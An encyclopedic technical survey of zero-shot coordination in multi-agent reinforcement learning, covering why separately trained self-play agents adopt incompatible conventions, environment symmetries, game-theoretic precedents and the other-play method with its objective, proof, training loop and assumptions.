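# Other-play and symmetry-based methods for zero-shot coordination

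## Why separately trained agents fail to coordinate

Zero-shot coordination is a problem in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. Two parties who have no contact each train an agent for the same cooperative task, and the two agents must then work together the first time they meet. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* and proposed a first method for it, other-play. Other-play and its successors start from the fact that many tasks contain options that differ only in their labels. Agents trained separately have no shared basis for choosing among these options, and symmetry-based methods keep them from choosing arbitrarily.

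A small game shows the difficulty. Two agents simultaneously choose left or right, and receive a reward of +1 if their choices match and −1 if they differ. They can play perfectly in two ways, by both choosing left or both choosing right. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two chess players, one of whom offers a handshake and the other a fist bump.

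Researchers usually train agents for such a game by self-play, in which one party controls both agents and adjusts them to raise the shared reward. Suppose the first agent goes left with probability p. Its partner then earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average by going left, and 1 − 2p by going right. At p = 0.5 the partner earns the same either way. At p = 0.51 left is slightly better, so the partner shifts towards left, which makes left better still for the first agent, and so on until both always go left. If p starts at 0.49, the same process ends with both always going right. Which side they settle on depends on the agents' random initial settings and the random actions they try early on. A single number, the seed, fixes all the randomness of a training run, and researchers treat agents from runs with different seeds as separately trained.

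An agent from a run that ended on left and a partner from a run that ended on right score −1 together every time, although each plays perfectly with the partner it trained with. In a large population of such agents, about half go left and half go right, so a random pair matches half the time and scores 0 on average, the same as two agents tossing coins. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that must avoid one another by swerving left or right. They learn one side or the other at random, and crash half the time when they meet robots from another training run.

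Self-play owes its reputation to chess, Go and poker, where it has produced superhuman players. In those games two opponents have strictly opposed interests, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that all optimal strategies in such games are interchangeable. In a cooperative game, by contrast, it can matter a great deal which optimal strategy training finds.

### The model of a cooperative task

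The standard model of a cooperative task is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It has a set of states and, for each agent, a set of actions and a set of observations. A transition rule T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability that the agents' joint action a in state s leads to state s′. An observation rule U(o | s′, a) gives the probability that the agents then receive the joint observation o, and all agents receive the same reward R(s′, a). The model also includes a starting distribution over states and a horizon, which is the number of steps in an episode. "Decentralised" means that each agent acts on its own observations, and "partially observable" means that these may leave out part of the state. The left/right game is about the simplest Dec-POMDP, with one decision and nothing to observe beforehand.

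Agents may remember. An agent's history τ lists what it has seen and done so far, and its policy π(a | τ) gives the probability of each action after each history. A joint policy π = (π¹, π²) holds one such rule for each agent. Its return is the expected total reward of an episode,

J(π) = E(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …),

where the discount factor γ, at most 1, can make later rewards count for less. Self-play looks for a joint policy with the highest J(π).

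Cross-play tests agents from separate runs with one another. If π and ρ are joint policies from two runs, their cross-play score is

XP(π, ρ) = ½ (J(π¹, ρ²) + J(ρ¹, π²)).

There are two terms because the players may have different roles, so the first player comes from π in one term and from ρ in the other. When π is "both left" and ρ is "both right", J(π) and J(ρ) are both 1, but XP(π, ρ) is −1.

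For more than two runs, researchers lay the results out in a cross-play matrix. The row gives the run that supplied the first player and the column the run that supplied the second. Here is the matrix for four seeds of the left/right game, two of which ended on each side:

| First player | Seed 1 (left) | Seed 2 (left) | Seed 3 (right) | Seed 4 (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 (left) | **+1** | +1 | −1 | −1 |
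| Seed 2 (left) | +1 | **+1** | −1 | −1 |
| Seed 3 (right) | −1 | −1 | **+1** | +1 |
| Seed 4 (right) | −1 | −1 | +1 | **+1** |

The diagonal holds the self-play scores, which average 1. The twelve entries off the diagonal average −1/3, because each of the four agents shares a convention with one other agent and follows the opposite convention to the remaining two. For n agents split evenly between the conventions, the off-diagonal average is −1/(n − 1), which approaches 0 as n grows. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) use the gap between the self-play and cross-play averages to judge whether agents depend on arbitrary conventions. The gap means little without the scores themselves, since the coin-tossing agents have no gap but average 0.

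A large cross-play matrix provides less evidence than its size suggests. Twelve seeds give 132 off-diagonal entries, but each seed appears in 22 of them, so one poor run can lower the scores in a whole row and column. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025), in *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, show that the usual average is sound but the usual estimate of its error is not, because it treats these entries as independent. They propose using each training run in only one pairing.

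### Symmetries of a task

Training cannot tell left from right in the small game because exchanging the two words changes nothing in it. The notion of an environment symmetry, or automorphism, makes this exact. Take a relabelling φ that maps states to states, actions to actions and observations to observations, one to one. It is a symmetry if, for every combination of states, actions and observations,

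- T(φ(s′) | φ(s), φ(a)) = T(s′ | s, a), so that relabelled actions lead to relabelled states with the same probability;
- U(φ(o) | φ(s′), φ(a)) = U(o | s′, a), so that the agents see the relabelled observations with the same probability;
- R(φ(s′), φ(a)) = R(s′, a), so that the rewards stay as they were.

Treutlein and colleagues and Forkel and colleagues also require that a state and its relabelled counterpart be equally likely at the start.

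Hu and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves up, down, left and right on a grid, with its goal in the middle of the room. Flipping the horizontal axis swaps the cell three steps to the left of the goal with the cell three steps to the right. The actions "left" and "right" must also be swapped, or the robot would move the wrong way and the first condition would fail. The vertical axis can be flipped in the same way, with "up" and "down" swapped. But if the robot always begins in the bottom left corner, either flip moves the start, so neither is a symmetry under the stricter definition.

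Flipping both axes is also a symmetry, and so is leaving everything unchanged. These four relabellings form a group, which means that the set contains the relabelling that changes nothing (the identity), each member has a member that undoes it, and applying any two members in turn gives a member of the set. Here, each flip undoes itself. The symmetries of any Dec-POMDP form a group. The left/right game has only two symmetries, the identity and the swap, but a card game with five interchangeable colours has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120.

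A symmetry also turns one policy into another. The policy φ(π) does after a relabelled history what π does after the original one:

φ(π)(φ(a) | φ(τ)) = π(a | τ).

The swap turns "both left" into "both right". Since the relabelled task is the same task, J(φ(π)) = J(π) for every joint policy, so relabelling a best policy gives another best policy. Muglich and colleagues note that a learning algorithm may therefore end at either, unless something such as the initial settings or an adjustment of the rewards biases it. But the equality holds only when φ relabels both agents. If φ relabels only the second agent's part of a best policy, J(π¹, φ(π²)) in the left/right game is −1. Two agents trained separately may be in this position, each with a best policy that is a relabelling of the other's.

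### Symmetry breaking and equivariance

An agent breaks a symmetry when it chooses one of several options that differ only in their labels. This can be harmless. If the reward were +1 whatever the two agents did, an agent that always went left would break the symmetry without lowering the score with any partner. Muglich and colleagues therefore say that a joint policy *incompatibly* breaks a symmetry φ when J(π) > XP(π, φ(π)), meaning that it scores higher when paired with itself than with its relabelled version.

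An equivariant policy is the opposite of a symmetry-breaking one. Every symmetry leaves it unchanged, so φ(π) = π for all φ in the group. Relabelling what the agent sees changes its actions in the same way. For example, a robot that first closes the horizontal distance to the goal and then the vertical distance is equivariant under the four relabellings of the room, so it makes the mirror-image move when placed in the mirror-image cell.

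Equivariance differs from invariance, where the action stays the same when the observation changes. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Muglich, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with an agent that looks at coloured circles. An invariant policy depends only on how many circles there are, while an equivariant policy changes its action correspondingly when the colour changes. An invariant robot would be of little use in the grid, because if it went right from a cell to the left of the goal, it would also go right from the mirror-image cell, away from the goal.

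An equivariant agent is not necessarily a good partner. In the left/right game, it must give both actions the same probability, so it averages 0. Choosing uniformly at random is equivariant in every task but is usually a poor policy. Equivariance helps when a task has an option that is distinguishable from the rest. Forkel and colleagues describe a game with three actions. Two agents who both choose the first, or both the second, receive 2; if one chooses the first and the other the second, they receive −2; if either chooses the third, they receive 1. The only non-trivial symmetry swaps the first two actions. Self-play finds one of the conventions worth 2, but a large population of self-play agents averages 0 in cross-play. Agents that always take the third action break no symmetry and receive 1 with any partner, which is 1 less than self-play agents receive with their training partners but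 1 more than they average in cross-play.

Agents built on large language models fail in much the same way, even though they read a description of the task instead of training on it. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) had such models play a signalling game. Alice sees a cat or a dog. She can signal to Bob with a light, which uses up no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that he can see the animal. Bob earns the pair 10 points for a right guess and loses them 10 for a wrong one. "Light on means cat" and "light on means dog" are equally good conventions. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer either, and then used the light to mean a cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, as Bob, took "light on = dog" to be the natural reading. Removing the wall would have let them secure 5 points. Greater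 capability did not reliably solve the problem: the newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2, while Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did so more often when they reasoned for longer.

### What the parties may share

Hu and colleagues ask which learning rule several designers should agree on if their agents must later interact in Dec-POMDPs that no one can specify in advance. For example, cars from different firms may meet in unfamiliar traffic. Each designer independently uses the agreed rule to train a joint policy, then takes one agent from that policy to interact with the other designers' agents.

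So the parties may share a general method. They may not train their agents together or exchange policies or seeds, and neither side gets to observe how the other's agent behaves before the two meet. An agreement to go right would solve the left/right game at once, but it would be a rule for one task, and the method has to serve for tasks not yet known. (How much else the parties may settle beforehand, down to the code, became a matter of dispute in 2021.)

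Ad hoc teamwork is the problem of building one agent that can join unfamiliar teammates as they are (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022, *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*). For instance, the agents in *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) learn to work out which conventions their teammates can follow. In zero-shot coordination, by contrast, each designer may assume that the partner was produced by the same general method, so both sides can avoid arbitrary conventions from the outset.

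Papers define "zero-shot coordination" differently. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) uses it to mean cooperation with any new partner, including one trained with a different algorithm. Symmetry-based methods address the narrower problem in which both agents are trained with the same algorithm.

Even for the narrower problem, experimenters nearly always run one program with different seeds, as a convenient substitute for parties who would each write their own. Wolski and colleagues tested this substitution for other-play in Yokai, a cooperative game. They made 22 versions of one training program by varying details such as the type of neural network and the learning-rate schedule, and trained eight seeds of each. They discarded eleven versions that played too poorly even in self-play. Among the other eleven, agents averaged 4.89 points with partners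 from the same version and 4.85 with partners from another, a difference well within the margin of error. This result is reassuring, but it covers only one game and one coordination method, and teams that write their programs from scratch may differ in ways that no setting in a shared program captures.

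## Coordination without common labels in game theory before 2020

Game theorists studied choices among options that differ only in their labels decades before Hu and colleagues named zero-shot coordination. In a famous example from Thomas Schelling, two friends have lost each other in New York City and must each decide where to go to meet, without being able to communicate. Any place is as good as any other if both go there. Schelling proposed looking for a focal point, an option that stands out to both people because of what they already know about it. Grand Central Station may be a focal point because it is a landmark, although meeting there is worth no more than meeting on an ordinary street corner.

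Focal points depend on information outside the game's formal description. A table of rewards for the New York problem would list thousands of identical options, with nothing to single out the station. Treutlein and colleagues therefore distinguish focal points, and social conventions such as driving on one side of the street, from solutions that use only the abstract structure of the problem. People with a common background can coordinate very well using focal points, but a player without that background cannot use them. Other game theorists asked what players can achieve when they share the table of rewards but not the names in it.

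### A solution that does not depend on names

Many games have several Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies from which no player can gain by departing alone. Harsanyi and Selten (1988), in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, proposed criteria for selecting a single equilibrium as the solution of any noncooperative game. One of their requirements is that the solution must not depend on the names of the players and strategies. Suppose that f renames the players and strategies of a game G and so turns it into a game G′, with the payoffs otherwise unchanged. If S(G) is the solution of the first game, the solution of the second must be

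S(G′) = f(S(G)).

When a renaming f maps the game G to itself, the condition becomes S(G) = f(S(G)), so the solution must stay the same under every symmetry of the game. An equivariant joint policy satisfies this condition.

In a pure matching game, the requirement leaves only one candidate. Suppose the left/right game pays 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. It has three equilibria: both players go left, both go right, or both toss a fair coin. Swapping the labels exchanges the first two, so only the coin toss can be the solution. It pays 1/2 on average, while each of the rejected equilibria pays 1.

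The loss grows with the number of options. A matching game with k options has 2ᵏ − 1 equilibria, one for each non-empty set of options, in which both players choose uniformly at random from that set. Only the equilibrium that uses all k options is unchanged by every renaming of the options, and its expected payoff, 1/k, is the lowest. With ten options, the requirement selects an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.1 over ten with a payoff of 1. But an instruction such as "both choose the fourth option" does not help players who number the options differently.

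Players can meet this requirement and still coordinate without relying on chance in some games, such as the three-action game described earlier, where both can take the safe third action.

The players' own names also count as arbitrary. Suppose two people meet at a narrow door and receive a payoff of 1 if exactly one of them steps forward. If nothing distinguishes them, they must both step forward with the same probability, so they succeed at most half the time. But a small difference in the rules can remove this symmetry. *The canonical extensive form of a game form Part II. Representation* contains an example in which swapping the two players leaves the game unchanged if only strategies and outcomes are considered. If the rules also make player 1 move first, and both players know this, they can tell their roles apart.

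Harsanyi and Selten meant their theory for analysing games. Treutlein and colleagues point out that computing its solution would be infeasible for games as large as those used in reinforcement learning.

### Making a common label through play

Players who meet repeatedly can also use their memory of past play to coordinate. Crawford and Haller (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, studied repeated games between players who have identical preferences but no common language for their actions. One player may call the two actions "top" and "bottom" while the other calls them "left" and "right". Because neither knows how the other's words match their own, they cannot follow an instruction such as "play top and left".

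Crawford and Haller call a pair of strategies attainable if it does not require the players to share a language. Each player must treat alike any actions that they cannot tell apart, and players whose positions are indistinguishable must follow the same strategy. Crawford and Haller hypothesize that players choose an attainable pair with the highest payoff over the whole repeated game. If the players did share a language, every pair would be attainable and they would match from the first round.

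In the repeated matching game with two actions, both players see the result of every round. At the start neither has any reason to favour one action, so they choose at random and match with probability 1/2. After a match, each player can distinguish the action that produced it from the one that did not. If both repeat the successful action, they match in every later round. Crawford and Haller describe such a precedent as a focal point. Unlike Grand Central Station, the players created this focal point themselves and need no common background to recognise it.

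A mismatch also lets each player tell the actions apart, as "the one I played" and "the one my partner played". The players will match in the next round only if exactly one of them switches, and because their positions are alike, both must switch with the same probability q. The chance that exactly one switches is 2q(1 − q), which peaks at 1/2 when q = 1/2, so they can do no better than toss coins again until they match. If they had distinct roles, the first player could stay and the second could switch, and they would be certain to match in round two.

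With three actions, the players can coordinate after at most one mismatch. Goyal and Janssen (1996), in *Can We Rationally Learn to Coordinate?*, quote Crawford and Haller's rule for this case. Each player first chooses one of the three actions at random. If they match, they repeat that action. If they do not, both switch to the action neither of them played and keep playing it, so they match from the second round on. The table gives the probability of a match in each round.

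| Round | Two actions, coin toss every time | Two actions, using the precedent | Three actions, Crawford and Haller's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1 |
| Expected matches in four rounds | 2.00 | 3.06 | 3.33 |

However long the game lasts, players with two actions average at most one mismatch, and players with three average two thirds of a mismatch. The third action makes it harder to match in the first round but makes the game easier overall.

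Crawford and Haller also show that optimal play of this kind is consistent with subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player could gain by deviating alone at any point in the game. In some of their examples, players begin with dominated strategies, which give a lower payoff than some alternative whatever the partner does, because doing so may set a useful precedent.

Andreas Blume's *Coordination and Learning with a Partial Language* (2000) studies cases in which players share some structure but lack a full common language. To see how this can help, suppose that five options lie on a circle and that both players know which options are neighbours, but not where the other starts counting or in which direction. If they choose different options in the first round, exactly one of the remaining three is equally far from both choices, so they can meet there in the second. Without the circle,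 they could not tell those three apart.

### When more than one rule is optimal

Crawford and Haller observe that, after a match in the two-action game, the players can use it as a precedent either by repeating their actions or by alternating in step between the matched pair of actions and the other pair. Both rules produce a match in every later round and give the same payoff.

Goyal and Janssen object that this reopens the original problem. If one player repeats and the other alternates, they mismatch in the very next round, although each is following an optimal rule. Goyal and Janssen distinguish two kinds of rationality here. Each player may do their part in *some* best pair of strategies, or the two players may together carry out *one* best pair. These amount to the same thing only when there is a single best pair. Crawford and Haller assume the second kind, and in Goyal and Janssen's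 view two separate individuals can achieve it only with the help of a further convention about which rule to use. (The choice between repeating and alternating returned in 2021 in the two-stage lever game, which Treutlein and colleagues used to examine other-play.)

People probably find repeating the more natural choice, but using this to justify repeating makes it a focal point, and the argument was supposed to work without shared ideas of what is natural.

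The objection does not apply to every game. With three actions, the two unmatched actions are still indistinguishable after a match, so the players cannot be sure of switching to the same one, and repeating the matched action is the only optimal rule. Goyal and Janssen accept that rational players without common labels can coordinate here, and also with five actions if the players care little enough about later rounds. The difficulty returns with four actions. After a mismatch, both players can choose at random between the two used actions, or both can choose between the two unused ones, and either way they match with probability 1/2. But if one player chooses from the used actions and the other from the unused ones, they cannot match.

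Goyal and Janssen also question whether players can learn to coordinate by observing each other for long enough. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had proved that players who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule will eventually predict each other's behaviour if their initial beliefs give some weight to what the partner really does. Goyal and Janssen describe a player for whom this condition fails. The partner always goes right. The player thinks the partner may go right for any number of rounds and then left for ever, but gives no weight to "always right". However often the partner goes right, the player considers left more likely next time, so the two never match. Even when the condition holds, the players may converge on tossing coins for ever, which is also an equilibrium. Goyal and Janssen therefore regard initial beliefs that lead to coordination as a kind of convention.

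Goyal and Janssen adapt a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman to show that even the instruction to repeat an action presupposes some agreement. One player calls the actions TOP and BOTTOM. The other uses TOTTOM for the first player's TOP through a certain round and for BOTTOM afterwards, and uses BOP for the opposite action. Suppose that in that round they match on the action one calls TOP and the other calls TOTTOM. If both resolve to repeat their action, they mismatch in the next round, and each can accuse the other of having changed. Crawford and Haller's players have an easier problem, because a fixed translation between their labels exists even though they do not know it. The environment symmetries of a Dec-POMDP are also fixed in this way, because one relabelling applies throughout an episode.

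### Randomising until matched in a longer task

Unlike a repeated matching game, where players face the same choice every round, a longer task may pose a coordination problem in only some states, and agents may be able to avoid it. Boutilier (1999), in *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems*, proposed a planning method for such tasks. The agents share one reward and can see the whole state, but they cannot agree on their choices in advance. When several actions are optimal, each agent chooses among them at random until their choices form an optimal joint action.

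Ordinary planning overvalues such states. Value iteration, a standard method, calculates a state's value from the rewards and states that can follow it, assuming that the agents take the best joint action, but agents who have not yet coordinated may fail to do so. Boutilier therefore adds to each state a record of how far coordination has got, such as whether the agents have already matched there, and calculates values for these enlarged states.

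For example, suppose that two agents receive 10 if they match and nothing if they do not, and may try again after a failure if they have attempts left. They can instead both take a safe action, which is worth 6 and ends their attempts. Ordinary planning values this choice at 10. But agents who choose at random match only half the time, so with one attempt left, trying to match is worth 5 on average and they should take the 6. With two attempts left, they should try to match, because they can still take the 6 if they fail, for an average of 8. If the same choice comes up again after a match, they can repeat the actions that worked and receive 10.

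In this method, a match can serve as a precedent only if both agents know that it happened, and in a Dec-POMDP one agent may not see what the other did. A designer also gave Boutilier's agents their rule for randomising, whereas Treutlein and colleagues describe zero-shot coordination as an attempt to have agents learn similarly robust strategies without anyone specifying the behaviour.

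## Other-play in 2020: the objective, the algorithm and the assumptions

Hu and colleagues presented other-play at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning. It leads agents to learn robust strategies by changing the partner they train with. In self-play, an agent's partner breaks every symmetry in the same way the agent does. In other-play, the partner follows the same joint policy under a random relabelling, so agents get little reward for conventions that depend on labels, even during training.

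### The lever game

Hu and colleagues introduce the method with a game of ten levers. Two strangers each pull one lever without communicating. They receive 1 point if they pull the same lever and nothing otherwise. They can only guess, so their expected score is 0.1. Hu and colleagues then lower the reward for one lever from 1 to 0.9. No outcome is worth more than before, but the players can now expect 0.9, because both can see from the rewards that one lever differs from the rest.

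Successful self-play can settle on any one of the nine levers that give a reward of 1, but never on the odd lever.

The symmetries of this game are the 9! = 362,880 ways of reordering the nine equal levers, which leave the odd lever in place. Suppose both players have learned to pull lever 4, which gives a reward of 1 if they match. A random symmetry turns the partner's lever 4 into any of the nine with equal probability, so the players match with probability 1/9 and their average reward is about 0.11. If both have learned to pull the odd lever, relabelling the partner's levers doesn't change its choice, and the reward is 0.9.

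Mixing the two choices does not help. If each player pulls the odd lever with probability p, they both pull it with probability p². They both pull one of the other nine with probability (1 − p)², and then match one time in nine. Their average reward is

V(p) = 0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9.

How a player divides the remaining probability among the nine levers makes no difference, because the random relabelling evens it out. The graph of V curves upwards, so its highest point is at one end, and V(1) = 0.9 is higher than V(0) = 1/9. If the odd lever paid x instead of 0.9, V(1) would be x, so choosing the odd lever would be best whenever it paid more than 1/9. More generally, a group of m interchangeable levers that pay x each is worth x/m. With two levers paying 0.9 and eight paying 1, the pair would be worth 0.45 and the eight 0.125.

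Hu and colleagues ran self-play and other-play on the ten-lever game and averaged the results over 30 seeds. The game is small enough that they could calculate exactly how changing the action probabilities would affect the expected reward, instead of estimating it from sampled play. The self-play agents earned 1.0 with their training partners but failed to coordinate with independently trained ones. The other-play agents earned 0.9 with both.

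The other-play objective alone did not guarantee their success, because a method that improves a policy in small steps can stop at a local maximum. If the partner pulls the odd lever with probability p, a player scores 0.9p on average by pulling it too and (1 − p)/9 by pulling any other. The odd lever is better only when p exceeds about 0.11. Agents that started with equal probabilities, so that p = 0.1, would move away from the odd lever and end with an average of 0.11 points.

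Some other ways of varying the training partner cannot solve the lever game. In k-level reasoning, the first agent acts at random and each new agent learns the best reply to the previous one. Against a random partner, a lever that pays 1 earns 0.1 on average and the lever that pays 0.9 earns 0.09, so the second agent arbitrarily picks one of the nine levers that pay 1, and every later agent picks the same one. Hu and colleagues had tried k-level reasoning and training a population of agents together in the card game Hanabi, and they remark in hindsight that both methods would necessarily fail in the lever game.

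### The two objectives

Self-play and other-play both search for a joint policy π = (π¹, π²), but they score it differently:

- self-play maximises J(π) = J(π¹, π²);
- other-play maximises J_OP(π) = E_φ J(π¹, φ(π²)), where φ is a symmetry drawn uniformly at random from the symmetry group Φ.

The table gives both values for five joint policies in the lever game.

| Joint policy | Self-play value | Other-play value |
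|---|---|---|
| Both pull lever 4, which pays 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| One pulls lever 4 and the other lever 5, which also pays 1 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Both choose at random among the nine levers that pay 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Both choose at random among all ten levers | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| Both pull the odd lever | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first three policies have very different self-play values but the same other-play value. To explain why, Hu and colleagues use a joint policy π_Φ, in which each player independently draws a random symmetry at the start of an episode and follows the relabelled version of their part of π until the end. They prove that J_OP(π) = J(π_Φ), so the other-play value of a policy is the ordinary return of this mixture.

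The proof uses two facts. First, relabelling both players by the same symmetry leaves their return unchanged. Second, because Φ is a group, applying a uniformly random member φ₂ followed by a fixed symmetry φ₁ also gives a uniformly random member of Φ, just as a fair wheel remains fair if someone turns it a further quarter after every spin.

1. By definition, J_OP(π) = E J(π¹, φ₂(π²)), with φ₂ random.
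2. Relabel both players by a second random symmetry φ₁. By the first fact the return stays the same, so J_OP(π) = E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₁(φ₂(π²))).
3. By the second fact, the combination of φ₁ and φ₂ is uniformly random whatever φ₁ is. It can therefore be replaced by a single symmetry drawn independently of φ₁, which gives J_OP(π) = E J(φ₁(π¹), φ₂(π²)).
4. Each player now follows an independently relabelled policy, which is the definition of π_Φ. Hence J_OP(π) = J(π_Φ).

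In the lever game, the first three policies in the table have the same mixture, in which both players choose at random among the nine levers.

The players must draw their symmetries independently. If one symmetry φ relabelled both of them, the first fact would give E J(φ(π¹), φ(π²)) = J(π), which is self-play again: two players who both switch from lever 4 to lever 8 still match. Relabelling only one player is enough, however, since the first and third steps of the proof give the same value. (An introductory formula in Treutlein and colleagues applies a single φ to both players, but their formal definition draws one for each.) For n agents, Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, write the objective as

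J_OP(π) = E J(φ¹(π¹), …, φⁿ(πⁿ)),

with a separate random symmetry for each agent.

In tasks with several steps, the mixture averages over whole episodes. Suppose the players pull levers twice and π selects lever 4 both times. Under π_Φ, a player picks one of the nine levers at random and pulls it twice. Averaging the action probabilities separately at each step would give two levers chosen independently. Treutlein and colleagues prove that an ordinary policy, which assigns action probabilities to each history, can reproduce the mixture exactly by using the agent's own earlier actions to infer which relabellings it may be following. They call the operation that turns π into π_Φ the symmetriser, and prove that its output is always equivariant.

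Maximising the other-play value therefore means finding the equivariant policy with the highest return. Harsanyi and Selten's requirement and Crawford and Haller's attainable strategies rest on a similar idea, which other-play turns into an objective that agents can train on.

But the trained policy need not be equivariant. When all ten levers give a reward of 1, every joint policy has an other-play value of 0.1. Agents that always pull lever 4 therefore score as well in training as agents that choose at random, and training does not push them to change.

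### The training loop

To train agents on the new objective, Hu and colleagues relabel what each agent sees and does. Each episode runs as follows.

1. For each agent i, the program draws a symmetry φᵢ uniformly and independently, and keeps it for the whole episode.
2. At every step, the program relabels agent i's observation with φᵢ before passing it on.
3. The agent chooses an action in its own labels. The program translates the action back with the inverse of φᵢ and carries it out in the environment.
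4. The agents receive the usual shared reward, and a self-play algorithm updates their policies as if the relabelled observations and actions were the original ones.

Suppose in one episode the real lever 4 appears to the first player as lever 7 and to the second as lever 2. They both pull it only if the first chooses 7 and the second chooses 2. These labels change in the next episode, so no fixed pair of choices among the nine levers works every time, while the odd lever keeps its label throughout.

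If agents can see each other's actions, the program must translate those actions too. It undoes the acting agent's relabelling and then applies the watching agent's relabelling. Benintendi and colleagues do the same with a signal that shows each agent where its partner is looking.

Other-play leaves the learning algorithm unchanged, so researchers can add it to almost any self-play method. Benintendi and colleagues, for instance, add it to independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in which each agent learns from its own observations. According to Hu and colleagues, training can converge only where each agent's policy is a best response to the uniform mixture of its partner's relabelled policies.

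Hu and colleagues compare other-play with domain randomisation, in which developers vary features of a training environment so that the trained system will not depend on them. For example, developers train an object detector on many camera angles so that it will recognise an object from any angle. Other-play varies how a partner breaks symmetries. The versions of the task differ only in their labels, and the method works only because the two agents receive different versions at the same time. If both agents received the same randomly relabelled version, the method would be ordinary domain randomisation, and they could still agree on a convention.

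Researchers had used symmetries in reinforcement learning before, mainly to save computation. They merged equivalent states, solved the smaller task and translated the solution back to the original. Hu and colleagues point out that this does not help separately trained agents choose among equivalent solutions, because a symmetry between solutions remains in the smaller task.

The 2020 definition assumes that all agents have the same sets of actions and observations, and does not include symmetries that swap agents. Treutlein and colleagues removed both restrictions, and Forkel and colleagues later allowed the available actions to differ from state to state.

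Hu and colleagues' version of other-play is equivalent to self-play in a modified Dec-POMDP, so it always has a deterministic optimal policy, as every Dec-POMDP does. Treutlein and colleagues show that this no longer holds once agents can be swapped. In their example, two interchangeable players each choose A or B. They receive 1 if they choose differently, −1/2 if both choose A and −1 if both choose B. A joint policy that assigns A to one player and B to the other has an other-play value of only 1/8, because each player independently draws one of the two roles and they draw the same one half the time. If each player independently chooses A with probability 4/7, they earn 1/7 on average. An algorithm that learns only deterministic policies would miss this solution, so Treutlein and colleagues used one that can learn action probabilities.

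### Other-play as an equilibrium

Hu and colleagues also ask whether a designer who expects others to use other-play should use it too. They treat the choice of method as a game between designers. Each designer chooses a learning rule, which takes a Dec-POMDP and produces a policy for that designer's agent. The designers share the reward their agents earn together. A pair of rules is a meta-equilibrium if neither designer could raise the expected reward by changing only their own rule. Hu and colleagues claim that other-play is the best reply to other-play, and that the best possible meta-equilibrium is for both designers to use it.

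They argue that if states and actions have no labels, a learning rule has no basis for producing π rather than a relabelled version φ(π), so it must produce every relabelled version with equal probability. If one designer's rule supplies the first player from π and the other designer's rule supplies the second player from ρ, then by the proof above their agents earn J_OP(π¹, ρ²) on average. No pair of rules can earn more than the maximum of J_OP. Two designers who arrive at the same maximising policy earn this maximum, so neither can gain by switching.

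In the lever game, both players pulling the odd lever is an equilibrium, because a player who switched alone would earn nothing. Choosing at random among the other nine levers is a worse equilibrium, in which the players earn 0.11 on average and neither would gain by switching alone to the odd lever.

Treutlein and colleagues conjecture that neural networks usually meet the requirement to produce all relabelled versions equally often if they start from random settings and represent each action as a separate input or output with no built-in order. Nothing in such a network favours lever 4 over lever 5, so over many seeds training should end at each equally often. They note that self-play may also meet the requirement. It still coordinates badly because it selects a policy by its return before the labels are mixed up, whereas other-play selects by the return afterwards.

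Treutlein and colleagues describe the proof as informal. Hu and colleagues do not define exactly what it means for a task to have no labels, and they write as if only one policy could maximise the other-play objective.

### What other-play assumes

Other-play requires the symmetries to be known before training starts. Hu and colleagues assume the set Φ is given and suggest that future methods might discover it. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *K-Level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, and Benintendi and colleagues also note this requirement. A designer can easily meet it when they can find the symmetries in a short table of rewards, but the symmetries of realistic tasks are seldom known.

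Both designers must also use the same set of symmetries. Suppose one designer overlooks every symmetry that moves lever 1, which pays 1. That designer's program then treats lever 1 as unique, and its agent pulls lever 1 because the odd lever pays only 0.9. The other designer's agent pulls the odd lever, so the two agents never match. Including false symmetries can be just as harmful. If both designers treated all ten levers as interchangeable, every joint policy would earn 0.099 in training, so training would give neither agent a reason to prefer the odd lever.

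A shared set of symmetries helps little if the partner trains by another method. In the lever game, an other-play agent scores nothing with a self-play partner, which always pulls one of the other nine levers. Treutlein and colleagues contrast this with ad hoc teamwork, where an agent trained to respond to a population of self-play agents would choose among those nine. It would score 0.11 on average with them but nothing with an other-play agent. Wolski and colleagues found in Yokai, however, that the designers need not write identical programs.

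The method also assumes that the players attach no shared meaning to labels. If both players could see that one of the nine equal levers was painted red, they might use it as a focal point and earn 1, but other-play would still have them choose the odd lever.

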